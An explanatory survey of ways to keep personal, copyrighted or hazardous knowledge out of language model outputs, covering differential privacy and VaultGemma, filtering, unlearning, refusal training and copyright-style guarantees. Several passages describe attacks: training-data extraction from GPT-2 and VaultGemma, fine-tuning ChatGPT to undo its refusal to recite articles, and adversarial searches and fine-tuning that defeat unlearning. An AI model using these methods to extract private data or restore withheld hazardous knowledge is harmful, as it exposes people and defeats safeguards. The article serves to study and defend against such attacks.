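# Formal guarantees and learned refusals as ways to keep knowledge out of language model outputs

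## What it means to keep knowledge out of a model's outputs

A large language model is a computer program that predicts and writes text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, and it learns some things that they, or the people concerned, would rather it did not reveal. The usual examples are personal details, long passages from copyrighted books, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers have four main ways to keep such material out of the model's outputs. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one piece of text can influence the model during training. Data filtering removes the material before training starts. Unlearning changes the trained model to remove the material. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests for it.

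How well formal guarantees and learned refusals work depends on what the developer wants to withhold. It might be a private phone number that appears on one web page, or a laboratory technique that thousands of pages describe and that is useful both for developing vaccines and for making a virus more dangerous. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered the first kind of information from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model: one person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and street address. They found these details without looking for that person. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 samples to which the model gave suspiciously high probability, and found that more than 600 were word-for-word training text, in some cases text that appeared in only one document.

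### Training, and where each approach acts

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokeniser that Google uses for its Gemma models makes every digit a separate token, so a ten-digit phone number takes ten. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The weights, usually billions of adjustable numbers, fix those probabilities. Training nudges the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts its training text. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, Carlini and colleagues write the loss as

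L(θ) = −log ∏ᵢ f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and f_θ for the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss reaches zero only when every token in the document gets a probability of 1. Taken literally, then, the objective rewards reciting the training data. Real models recite only part of it. Researchers call the encoding of specific training text in the weights memorisation, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives its signature as a very high probability for that text.

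Most learning happens in pretraining, the first and longest stage. Google pretrained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens, according to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning then trains the model on far less text to turn it into an assistant or specialise it. Developers filter data before pretraining, apply differential privacy (DP) during it, and usually carry out unlearning and refusal training afterwards. A safeguard that starts late does not undo what came earlier. For example, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues point out that applying DP only to fine-tuning leaves in place whatever the model memorised in pretraining.

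Four methods can help keep a phone number in the training data out of a model's outputs. A filter that recognises phone numbers deletes it before the model trains on the page. Differential privacy (DP) keeps the page but limits its influence, so the finished model answers much as it would have without the page. Unlearning starts from a model that may have memorised the number and edits the weights until the model stops producing it. A model with refusal training declines to give out the number, though its weights may still contain it.

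To keep out the laboratory technique, by contrast, a filter has to find thousands of pages and separate dangerous virology from ordinary biology. DP hardly helps with knowledge that appears in so many places. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) announce a one-billion-weight model that Google trained with DP from the start. They explain that the model essentially does not know a fact found in one training sequence but can generally supply a fact found in many. Unlearning has to disable knowledge that overlaps with biology worth keeping, and refusal training has to cover every way of asking for the technique.

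### Removal and suppression

Removal means changing the training or the weights so that the model no longer encodes the information. Suppression leaves the information in the weights and makes the model unlikely to output it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that discussions of unlearning conflate these two aims, and that neither can substitute for the other.

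Suppression costs less than removal. A model doesn't store the phone number in a row that an engineer could delete, as a database does. The dependable way to remove a document is to train a new model without it, which often costs too much for a large model. But a suppressed number may remain in the weights and appear in response to a different prompt, so suppression may not satisfy a law that requires deletion. An output filter, which checks answers before the user sees them, may even need its own copy of the number to block it. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, warns against describing filters around a model as removal from the model without evidence that attempts to recover the knowledge fail.

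Removing a document from the training data can also fail to keep its contents out of a model's outputs. A model that never saw the page with a particular phone number has still seen many other phone numbers, and Bogen and colleagues note that it could generate the missing one from what it learned about the rest. For a ten-digit number, this is mostly a theoretical worry. Their chemistry example is more serious. Formulas for toxic molecules follow from a high-school curriculum, so deleting every document about toxic molecules still leaves the information needed to derive them.

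Filtering counts as removal to the extent that it catches the material, and refusal training counts as suppression. DP prevents the model from encoding much about any single sequence, which is close to removal for the phone number but does almost nothing to keep out the technique. Unlearning aims at removal, but whether it succeeds is contested. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, concludes that existing methods mainly obscure knowledge, much as safety fine-tuning does.

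### Texts, facts and capabilities

A developer may want to withhold a specific text, a fact or a capability. A text is a particular sequence of tokens, such as a web page that lists a person's phone number. The developer can search the training data for it and compare the model's output with it token by token. The fact that the number belongs to that person can be stated in other words, and it may also appear on a second page that nobody thought to delete.

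A capability is something the model can do, such as talking a novice through a laboratory technique and working out why an attempt failed. It doesn't have to come from any identifiable set of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray French phrases in English pages. Bogen and colleagues distinguish information stated directly in the training data from latent information, which a model infers by combining many documents. Deleting documents works for the first kind but has no predictable effect on the second.

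Capabilities also depend on who is asking. In one of Bogen and colleagues' examples, the user already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs the model only to explain a difficult passage, or to supply the details of a single reaction that looks harmless on its own. The model could help this user without giving any answer that a developer would have thought to withhold.

### What an attacker can reach

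The weakest attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Security researchers call this black-box access, and some versions, including the one in the GPT-2 study, also let the attacker see the probabilities behind each answer. A gray-box attacker also knows something about how the model was built, such as which unlearning method its developer used. A white-box attacker has the model's weights. Most published evaluations of unlearning assume black-box access, an assumption that *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* considers too mild for most real deployments.

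Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data without releasing the weights. This gives customers more access than queries alone. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which a colleague fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to weaken its trained tendency not to recite training text. The altered model then produced passages of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

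Open-weight models give attackers full access to the model, because anyone can download and modify the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this the defining problem of open-weight safety. The developer of a closed model can monitor queries, filter answers and withdraw the model if it turns out to be unsafe. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone can run them without filters.

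An attacker can also put the missing information into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data without text related to biological threats, and the models did well on questions when also given a paper abstract that contained the answer. This hardly matters for the phone number, since anyone who can paste it into a prompt already has it. It matters more for the laboratory technique, because the user can supply a published protocol and get help understanding it. How much more is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that where a search tool can find the dangerous material, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model may add little.

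### Guarantees and test results

A formal guarantee holds against every attack within its definition, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee for Google's VaultGemma limits how much any single 1,024-token training sequence can influence the finished model, and this limit applies whether an attacker queries the model or studies its weights. The guarantee covers nothing outside that definition, so the model may state a fact that appears in hundreds of sequences without violating it.

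A test result applies only to the attacks that someone tried. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also tested VaultGemma, prompting it with the first 50 tokens of each of roughly a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed for small differences. This is reassuring about this way of prompting, but it doesn't show what an attacker could extract by choosing prompts more carefully or sampling many answers to each.

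In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied an unlearning method to Yi-34B, an open-weight model. They then attacked the original and unlearned versions with a program that searches for a string of characters that will break a model's defences. The search succeeded against the original in under 50 steps. Against the unlearned version, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor. They also trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to predict the answers from the unlearned model's internal activity, and these scored only slightly above chance. They took both results as signs of robustness, but the search covered just two questions and neither experiment fine-tuned the model. Rathi and Radford, citing several other studies, write that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning,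 in which an attacker trains the model further to restore what the developer withheld.

Tests are still indispensable, because for something as loosely bounded as a laboratory technique they are often all there is.

### How researchers measure what a model gives out

The standard experiment for texts is an extraction attack, which queries a model to make it output memorised training data. The usual version gives the model 50 tokens of a training passage and counts a success if the next 50 match. Cooper describes 50 tokens, roughly 37 English words, as the field's minimum for a valid claim. Shorter matches can occur simply because the text is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this problem on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, by comparing Wikipedia passages from its training set with passages written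 too late to be in it.

| Length of match | Passages in the training data | Baseline from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At ten tokens the baseline is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. At 50 it almost vanishes.

The phone number is ten tokens long, much shorter than the convention. By Cooper and colleagues' reasoning, a fair test would compare the probability the model gives the real number with the probabilities it gives invented numbers in the same format.

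Failing to extract a passage from a model is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and p can be very small even for memorised text. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 tries per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The rest of the memorised text is still in the weights, but extracting it is impractical unless something such as fine-tuning raises p.

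Hazardous knowledge needs another approach, since a public test on building weapons would itself be hazardous. Researchers use proxies, which are harmless or less harmful knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Blind guessing scores 25%. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues withheld another 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a check. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

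A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model can beat the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore used 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone, and a second version of the test that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

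Medical knowledge is a safer proxy for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to keep medicine out of small ones while preserving the rest of biology. Medicine is their forget domain, the subject matter a method tries to remove, and the rest of biology is part of the retain domain. Besides exam questions, they track the loss on medical articles, which shows differences even between models too weak to answer exam questions.

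Recovery cost is the fine-tuning tokens, compute or money needed to bring a model back to a stated level of the withheld knowledge. The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 steps over about 300 million tokens of biology text and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Recovery cost depends on the stated level, since raising a WMDP score by a few points takes less fine-tuning than restoring it in full. It also depends on the text the attacker trains on. With enough fine-tuning, anyone who has the published literature can reteach a model a withheld laboratory technique, but only someone who already has a withheld phone number can reteach it that number. If a model starts giving out the number after fine-tuning on unrelated text, the number was almost certainly still in the weights.

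## Differential privacy: the guarantee and what it costs

Training a language model starts from random weights and uses the text in random order, so the same data can produce many different models, some more likely than others. Differential privacy limits how much one piece of data, such as the page with the phone number, can change those likelihoods.

### The definition

Let M be the training procedure, D a set of training data, and D′ the same data with one privacy unit changed or taken out. The privacy unit is whatever the developer has chosen to protect: a sequence of tokens, a document, or everything that one person contributed. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, calls M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set T of possible results,

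Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

For any kind of result chosen beforehand, such as "a model that completes this phone number correctly", the probability of getting it when training with the page is at most e^ε times the probability without the page, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with D and D′ swapped, so the page can't make any result much less likely either.

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0 the page has no effect, at ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Vadhan has in mind values around 0.1, which language model developers rarely attempt.

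The allowance δ covers rare failures. Vadhan interprets it as an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe, such as publishing the whole dataset. In lecture slides, OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, points out that publishing one of n records at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ should be far below 1/n.

### What an attacker can learn

Suppose an attacker has a model trained with ε = 2 and suspects that a certain sequence was in its training data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the attacker's odds by how many times more likely training was to produce that model with the sequence than without it. Ignoring δ, differential privacy caps this factor at e², or about 7.4. An attacker who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, can reach odds of at most 7.4 to 99, or about 7%. An attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most about 88%.

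The cap holds even if the attacker knows every other sequence in the training data and has unlimited computing power. It weakens quickly as ε grows. The blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* gives an example in which an attacker can raise their certainty from 10% to 94% when ε = 5.

Getting the model to recite the phone number is much harder than detecting that the page was in the training data. Suppose the number appears on only one page, and a model that never saw the page would guess all ten digits correctly one time in ten billion. With ε = 2 and VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the chance of a correct answer stays below one in a billion even after training on the page. With ε = 10, a 1% suspicion that the page was in the training data could grow to over 99%, but the chance of reciting the number would still be at most about two in a million. This helps explain why DP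 with a large ε can still be useful against extraction. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership detection, but that earlier studies found even larger values effective against data reconstruction.

DP doesn't hide what the data show collectively. In Vadhan's example, an analysis finds that smoking is associated with lung cancer, and anyone who knows that you smoke can now infer that you are at higher risk. DP permits this inference because they could have made it without your record in the data. DP doesn't hide the laboratory technique either, because so many pages describe it that a model could learn it without any one of them.

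### Training with noise

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model's weights a little after each batch of examples. The differentially private version is called DP-SGD.

1. The program draws a random batch, including each training sequence independently with a small probability. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences on average.
2. For each sequence in the batch it computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the loss on that sequence would change with each weight. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient for the batch.
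3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's overall length exceeds a limit L, the program scales it down to length L, so that a strange page can't push the weights any harder than a dull one.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to every entry in the total. The noise has standard deviation σL, and for VaultGemma σ was about 0.61.
5. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, according to this noisy total, and draws a new batch. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps.

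Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, writes one step as

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η ( Σ clip(∇ℓ(θᵢ₋₁, d), L) + ξᵢ ), where clip(g, L) = g / max{1, ‖g‖/L}

The sum runs over the sequences d in the batch, ∇ℓ is the gradient, η is the step size and ξᵢ is the noise.

The noise obscures rare information but leaves common information detectable. One sequence can move the weights a distance of at most L, and the noise along that direction is typically 0.61L, so the sequence's contribution is hard to detect. If 10,000 sequences in the batch push in the same direction, they can contribute up to 10,000L against the same noise. Larger batches therefore make common information much easier to learn.

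The developer still has to account for the total privacy loss over all the steps. Each noisy update gives slight evidence for or against the presence of a given sequence in the training data. Adding up the ε of every step gives a valid total, but one that greatly overstates the loss. Vadhan shows that the total can grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps (about 316 for 100,000 steps), because some updates happen to point towards the sequence and others away from it, and these partly cancel. Current software gets a tighter total by computing the full distribution of the privacy loss for one step and combining it across all of them. In practice developers fix ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, then solve for the least noise that meets the guarantee. Ganesh's version of the accounting assumes an attacker who sees the weights after every step, which is more than anyone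 gets from a finished model.

### Why later fine-tuning cannot weaken the guarantee

If a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, anything computed from its output without going back to the data is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. Researchers call this the post-processing property, and Vadhan gives a short proof. Suppose someone transforms the finished model by a fixed recipe. Each possible result comes from some set of models, and the definition already limits the probability of every set of models. A recipe with random steps is a mixture of fixed recipes, so the same limit applies.

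Prompting a model and reading its answer is such a recipe. So are compressing the weights, searching them for traces of a document, and fine-tuning the model on other data. Fine-tuning matters in practice because Google released VaultGemma as a pretrained model for others to adapt, according to its model card, *VaultGemma 1B*. However long an attacker fine-tunes it on unrelated text, the bound on what the model reveals about any one pretraining sequence stays the same.

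"Other data" is an important condition. A company that fine-tunes VaultGemma on its customers' emails without DP gives those customers no protection at all.

### Private fine-tuning on an ordinary model

Applying DP only to the fine-tuning of an ordinary model takes much less compute than pretraining with DP. Suppose a hospital downloads an ordinary model and fine-tunes it on patients' notes with DP-SGD. The dataset D in the definition is now the collection of notes. Training on D and training on D′ start from the same base model, so the two cases don't differ in their pretraining data. The guarantee therefore covers the patients but not a person whose phone number the base model memorised.

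Fine-tuning might make the model less likely to produce the number, but the developer would have to test for that. According to *VaultGemma*, Google's technical report, calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, and the risk is greatest with open weights, which attackers can probe for as long as they like.

### Repeated text

The basic guarantee concerns one privacy unit. If the phone number appears in k sequences, the relevant comparison is between training with all k and training with none. Moving from one dataset to the other takes k changes, and each change multiplies the bound by another e^ε. Adding up the δ terms along the way gives the group privacy bound: M satisfies the definition for groups of k with

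(kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ)

in place of (ε, δ). Both terms grow quickly with VaultGemma's values of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The last column of the table ignores δ except where it makes the bound useless.

| Sequences with the text (k) | Factor e^(kε) | δ term | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7% |
| 2 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 36% |
| 3 | 403 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 80% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.00013 | 99.99% |
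| 12 | 26 billion | 4.7 | no limit |

A document could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times because Google sampled its better sources more often than others, although the figure was below three for most sources. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit, so ε rises to 14 for a page with seven copies, and the bound no longer hides whether the page was in the data. It still offers some protection against recitation. If a model trained without the page would guess the phone number one time in ten billion, the bound limits the chance to about one in 4,000 for a model trained on seven copies.

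For a fact found in 1,000 sequences, ε is 2,000 and the δ term is a number with more than 800 digits. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out. With this formula, the same is already true of a fact found in twelve sequences.

The formula is looser than necessary because it covers any private procedure and doesn't use the details of DP-SGD. Ganesh's method uses the fact that only a few of the k copies, and usually none, will land in any one batch. This gives the exact worst case and avoids a numerical problem that made a standard Google tool report an infinite ε for groups of nine or more in one typical setting. But better accounting can't provide a useful guarantee for the fact with 1,000 copies. Ganesh uses k times the single-example ε as a lower limit on the true value, and for this fact that limit would still be 2,000.

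Long texts pose the same problem as repeated ones. A book of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences, so VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence separately but gives no useful bound for the whole book. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna write that protecting each user's data as one unit would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to which user. That is seldom possible with web text.

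### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture of text as Gemma 2 27B. Its differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence can contain several short documents or part of a long one.

This δ is less strict than it looks. The mixture's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so 1/n is roughly 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The δ used is slightly larger than that, while under OpenDP's rule it should be far smaller. McKenna and colleagues describe a δ of around 1/n as common in the field. The rule is meant to exclude procedures that publish a random record, and DP-SGD doesn't fail that way. DP-SGD also satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs at once, so the same model has a guarantee with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

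Google's test on about a million training passages, described earlier, detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but some in every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison. But the passages were a broad sample, and most text in such a sample appears only once or a few times in the training data.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma where its guarantee is weakest. They took about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and whose first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of similar size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%. In one case it completed a SHA-1 hash, a string nobody could plausibly guess.

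Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this contradicts the theorem. Google hasn't released the training data, so they couldn't count how often each passage occurs in it, and a passage with five copies in the Pile may have hundreds on the web. Some of the completions may also be predictable text that a model could produce without having seen it. But the experiment shows that "no detectable memorisation" is a more accurate description of the sample Google tested than of the model as a whole.

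The model is also considerably weaker than an ordinary one. Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained without DP, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
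| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is fair to slightly generous, since GPT-2 beats the private model on three of the six tests they share. The private model trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which depends on knowing particular facts and is where one would expect DP to do the most harm.

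The guarantee limits only what VaultGemma itself reveals about the people in its training data. Google had already released Gemma 2 models trained on the same mixture without DP, so a phone number that VaultGemma protects may be recoverable from one of them. People would be fully protected only if every model trained on their data had such a guarantee.

### Why private models are small

McKenna and colleagues worked out how best to allocate a fixed amount of computation in private training. They trained BERT models, an older type that fills in masked words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights and 18 levels of noise. They used the results to estimate the loss for untested combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps.

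McKenna and colleagues found that the best model trained with differential privacy is far smaller than the best ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. For 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million weights with differential privacy, compared with about ten billion under ordinary scaling laws. The smaller size leaves more computation for larger batches, which reduce the effect of the noise. A good ratio of training tokens to weights is about 20 for an ordinary model, and usually between 1,000 and 100,000 for a private model with ε between 1 and 10.

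VaultGemma follows this advice. It trained on 100,000 batches totaling about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 53,000 per weight. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which under the 20-to-1 rule would suit an ordinary model of about 50 billion weights. VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of what Google had predicted from a refined version of these scaling laws, so the approach seems to carry over from BERT to modern text generators.

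Privacy budget, data and computation have to grow together. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit from computation beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model had 114 million weights. Relaxing the privacy guarantee on its own also soon stops helping. Even at ε = 1,000, the best ratio of tokens to weights behaved more like it does at ε = 1 than without DP. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could require data from a billion people, a generous ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations.

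More than a year after its release, VaultGemma still appears to be the largest publicly known language model trained with DP from the start. The leading models of late 2026 are so much more capable that it could not substitute for them.

### Facts that a private model gets wrong

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models tend to write something false about what they failed to learn, rather than leave it out.

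They first tested private fine-tuning. The guarantee would be meaningless if the base model had already seen the fine-tuning text, so they chose GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data ends in 2020. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that editors created after that date. Then they gave the model a title, had it write the article, and used an automatic checker to split the text into single claims and compare them with the real article.

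| Model | Claims supported, AI articles | Claims supported, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning are modest, and the one for ε = 16 on AI articles isn't statistically significant. The first row suggests a milder reading than the paper's title, because private fine-tuning left the model about as accurate as before. Most of the loss is therefore a failure to learn the new facts. Ramesh and colleagues also found no significant damage to GPT-J's knowledge from pretraining. Human annotators agreed with the general direction of the results but often disagreed with the checker on individual claims.

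Private pretraining had a larger effect. On the AI articles, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were accurate, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 49.4% for Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training mixture as VaultGemma but is twice its size. On the science articles, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and both Gemma models scored about 50%. The science articles were probably in VaultGemma's training data, but it did about as well on them as GPT-2, which scored 39.1% and was trained before any of them existed.

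Part of the explanation is that noise flattens the model's predictions. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately fine-tuned models spread 90% of the next-token probability over more candidate tokens. On unfamiliar material, the ranking of the candidates also changed, so a wrong name could become more likely than the right one.

They also measured how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained a small version of GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Without DP, the model learned a fact that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 and below it learned nothing, even from facts that appeared 900 times. When they started from random weights, as in pretraining, it learned nothing at ε = 108 or below.

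Those thresholds wouldn't hold for VaultGemma, which answers some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2. Learning depends on the noise relative to the batch, and VaultGemma's batches of half a million sequences dilute the noise far more than a small experiment can. But the results do show that a fact can lose the proof's protection long before a model reliably learns it. VaultGemma's group privacy bound stops protecting a fact at twelve copies, while in this experiment 900 copies were not enough to teach one, even at a looser ε. In between, only testing will show whether the model has learned the fact.

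## Guarantees about information instead of training records

Differential privacy (DP) doesn't keep a model from learning the laboratory technique and isn't meant to. According to *VaultGemma*, private pretraining should still give a model general knowledge, without undue influence from any single document.

Even a personal secret doesn't always correspond to a single training record. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the example of a company credit card that more than a hundred employees share. Its number could appear in any of their emails, and whether a model may reveal it depends on who is asking.

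A theorem that fits these cases would have to be about the information itself, wherever it appears and however it is worded. Several research groups have looked for one. They all had to define the forbidden information mathematically, and most of the weaknesses in their results come from that step.

### Masking secrets, with noise for the ones missed

Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) observe in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* that most of an email is not secret. Differential privacy protects all of it equally, which lowers the model's quality. They protect only the secret, which they define as a continuous stretch of text such as a phone number.

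A secret is (ε, δ)-confidential if training on the original text gives nearly the same distribution of models as training on a copy with a blank marker in place of the secret. This definition uses the same inequality as DP, but both datasets keep the rest of the page. An attacker may learn that someone gave out a phone number, but not which number.

A program that found and masked every secret would achieve ε = 0 without any noise. Real screening programs miss some, so confidentially redacted training adds DP as a second layer:

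1. When a sentence occurs more than once, the developer keeps the first copy and masks the others.
2. A screener, such as a program that recognises names and numbers, masks the secrets it finds.
3. A more cautious screener flags sentences that might still contain a secret. These sentences, together with every sentence that contains a mask, form the private set. Everything else is public.
4. Training alternates between ordinary gradient descent on the public set and DP-SGD on the private set.

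A secret that the ordinary screener masks has ε = 0. If only the cautious screener catches it, it gets the ε of DP-SGD, and if both miss it, it gets no protection. Zhao and colleagues also prove an average guarantee for a secret drawn at random from some population. If the ordinary screener misses a fraction γ of such secrets and the cautious one a fraction δ₂, the guarantee becomes

ε′ = ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)), δ′ = γδ + δ₂

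With ε = 2, an ordinary screener that misses 10% of secrets lowers ε′ to 0.49, and one that misses 1% lowers it to 0.06. But if the cautious screener misses one secret in a thousand, δ′ is at least 0.001, about nine million times the δ of VaultGemma. The developer can avoid this by treating every sentence as private, but that means running DP-SGD on the whole redacted dataset, with its usual drawbacks. In practice, the developer also has to estimate the miss rates by testing the screeners on a labelled sample. The proof uses these estimates to derive the privacy guarantee, so any error in them carries over to the guarantee.

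Zhao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and on an older type of network, using two sets of about 10,000 customer-service dialogues. They planted ten sentences with random six-digit ID numbers, 20 times each, and checked how highly the trained model ranked the real numbers among all possible ones. The planted numbers ranked no better than chance with their method, even when the screener missed half the secrets, but became easy to pick out with masking alone once the screener missed a few. Removing repeated sentences probably explains part of the success, since each planted sentence had 19 exact copies. The redacted GPT-2 predicted ordinary text almost as well as one trained without protection.

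The method suits a phone number well. The laboratory technique is much harder to protect, because no single stretch of text contains it. If a developer marks 5,000 different passages as secret and the screener misses 1% of them, or 50 passages, the guarantee for the passages as a group has an ε 50 times the original, which is 100 if DP-SGD had ε = 2. The same growth in ε makes group privacy useless for repeated text. The definition also permits anything a model could work out from the remaining text, because it compares the model only with one trained on masked text.

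### Near access-freeness

Copyright law separates information that a model may use from information that it may not by protecting an author's particular expression and leaving ideas and facts free for anyone to use. To prove copying in the United States, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) bases a definition on these two requirements.

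For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

The model can therefore produce a near-copy of C at most 2^k times as often as the safe model, which was trained without C. Suppose the safe model would reproduce a passage with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰. With k = 20, the probability for p is at most 2⁻¹³⁰, which is still negligible. If the user pastes the passage into the prompt and asks for a copy, both models will reproduce it, and the definition allows this.

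A developer can meet the definition without adding noise. The developer splits the training data into two halves so that each work appears in only one, and trains a model on each half. The combined model assigns each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these to add up to 1. Suppose each half-model outputs one memorised work half the time and otherwise has the same output distribution as the other. Each memorised work has probability zero under the other model, so the combined model never produces it, and k is only 1. If the two models' output distributions differ by 1%, the combined model differs from each of them by at most 1%. Vyas and colleagues also give a version that is easier to run, which draws answers from an ordinary model and rejects any that are far more likely under that model than under one of the half-models.

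Near access-freeness constrains a model's outputs, not its weights. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model whose weights encode the entire training set could still satisfy it. It therefore guarantees suppression rather than removal, and it offers little protection for an open-weight model, since an attacker could query the half-models separately or fine-tune them. It also preserves any knowledge found in both halves of the training data. That is appropriate for ideas, which copyright does not protect, but not for the laboratory technique, which both halves would contain.

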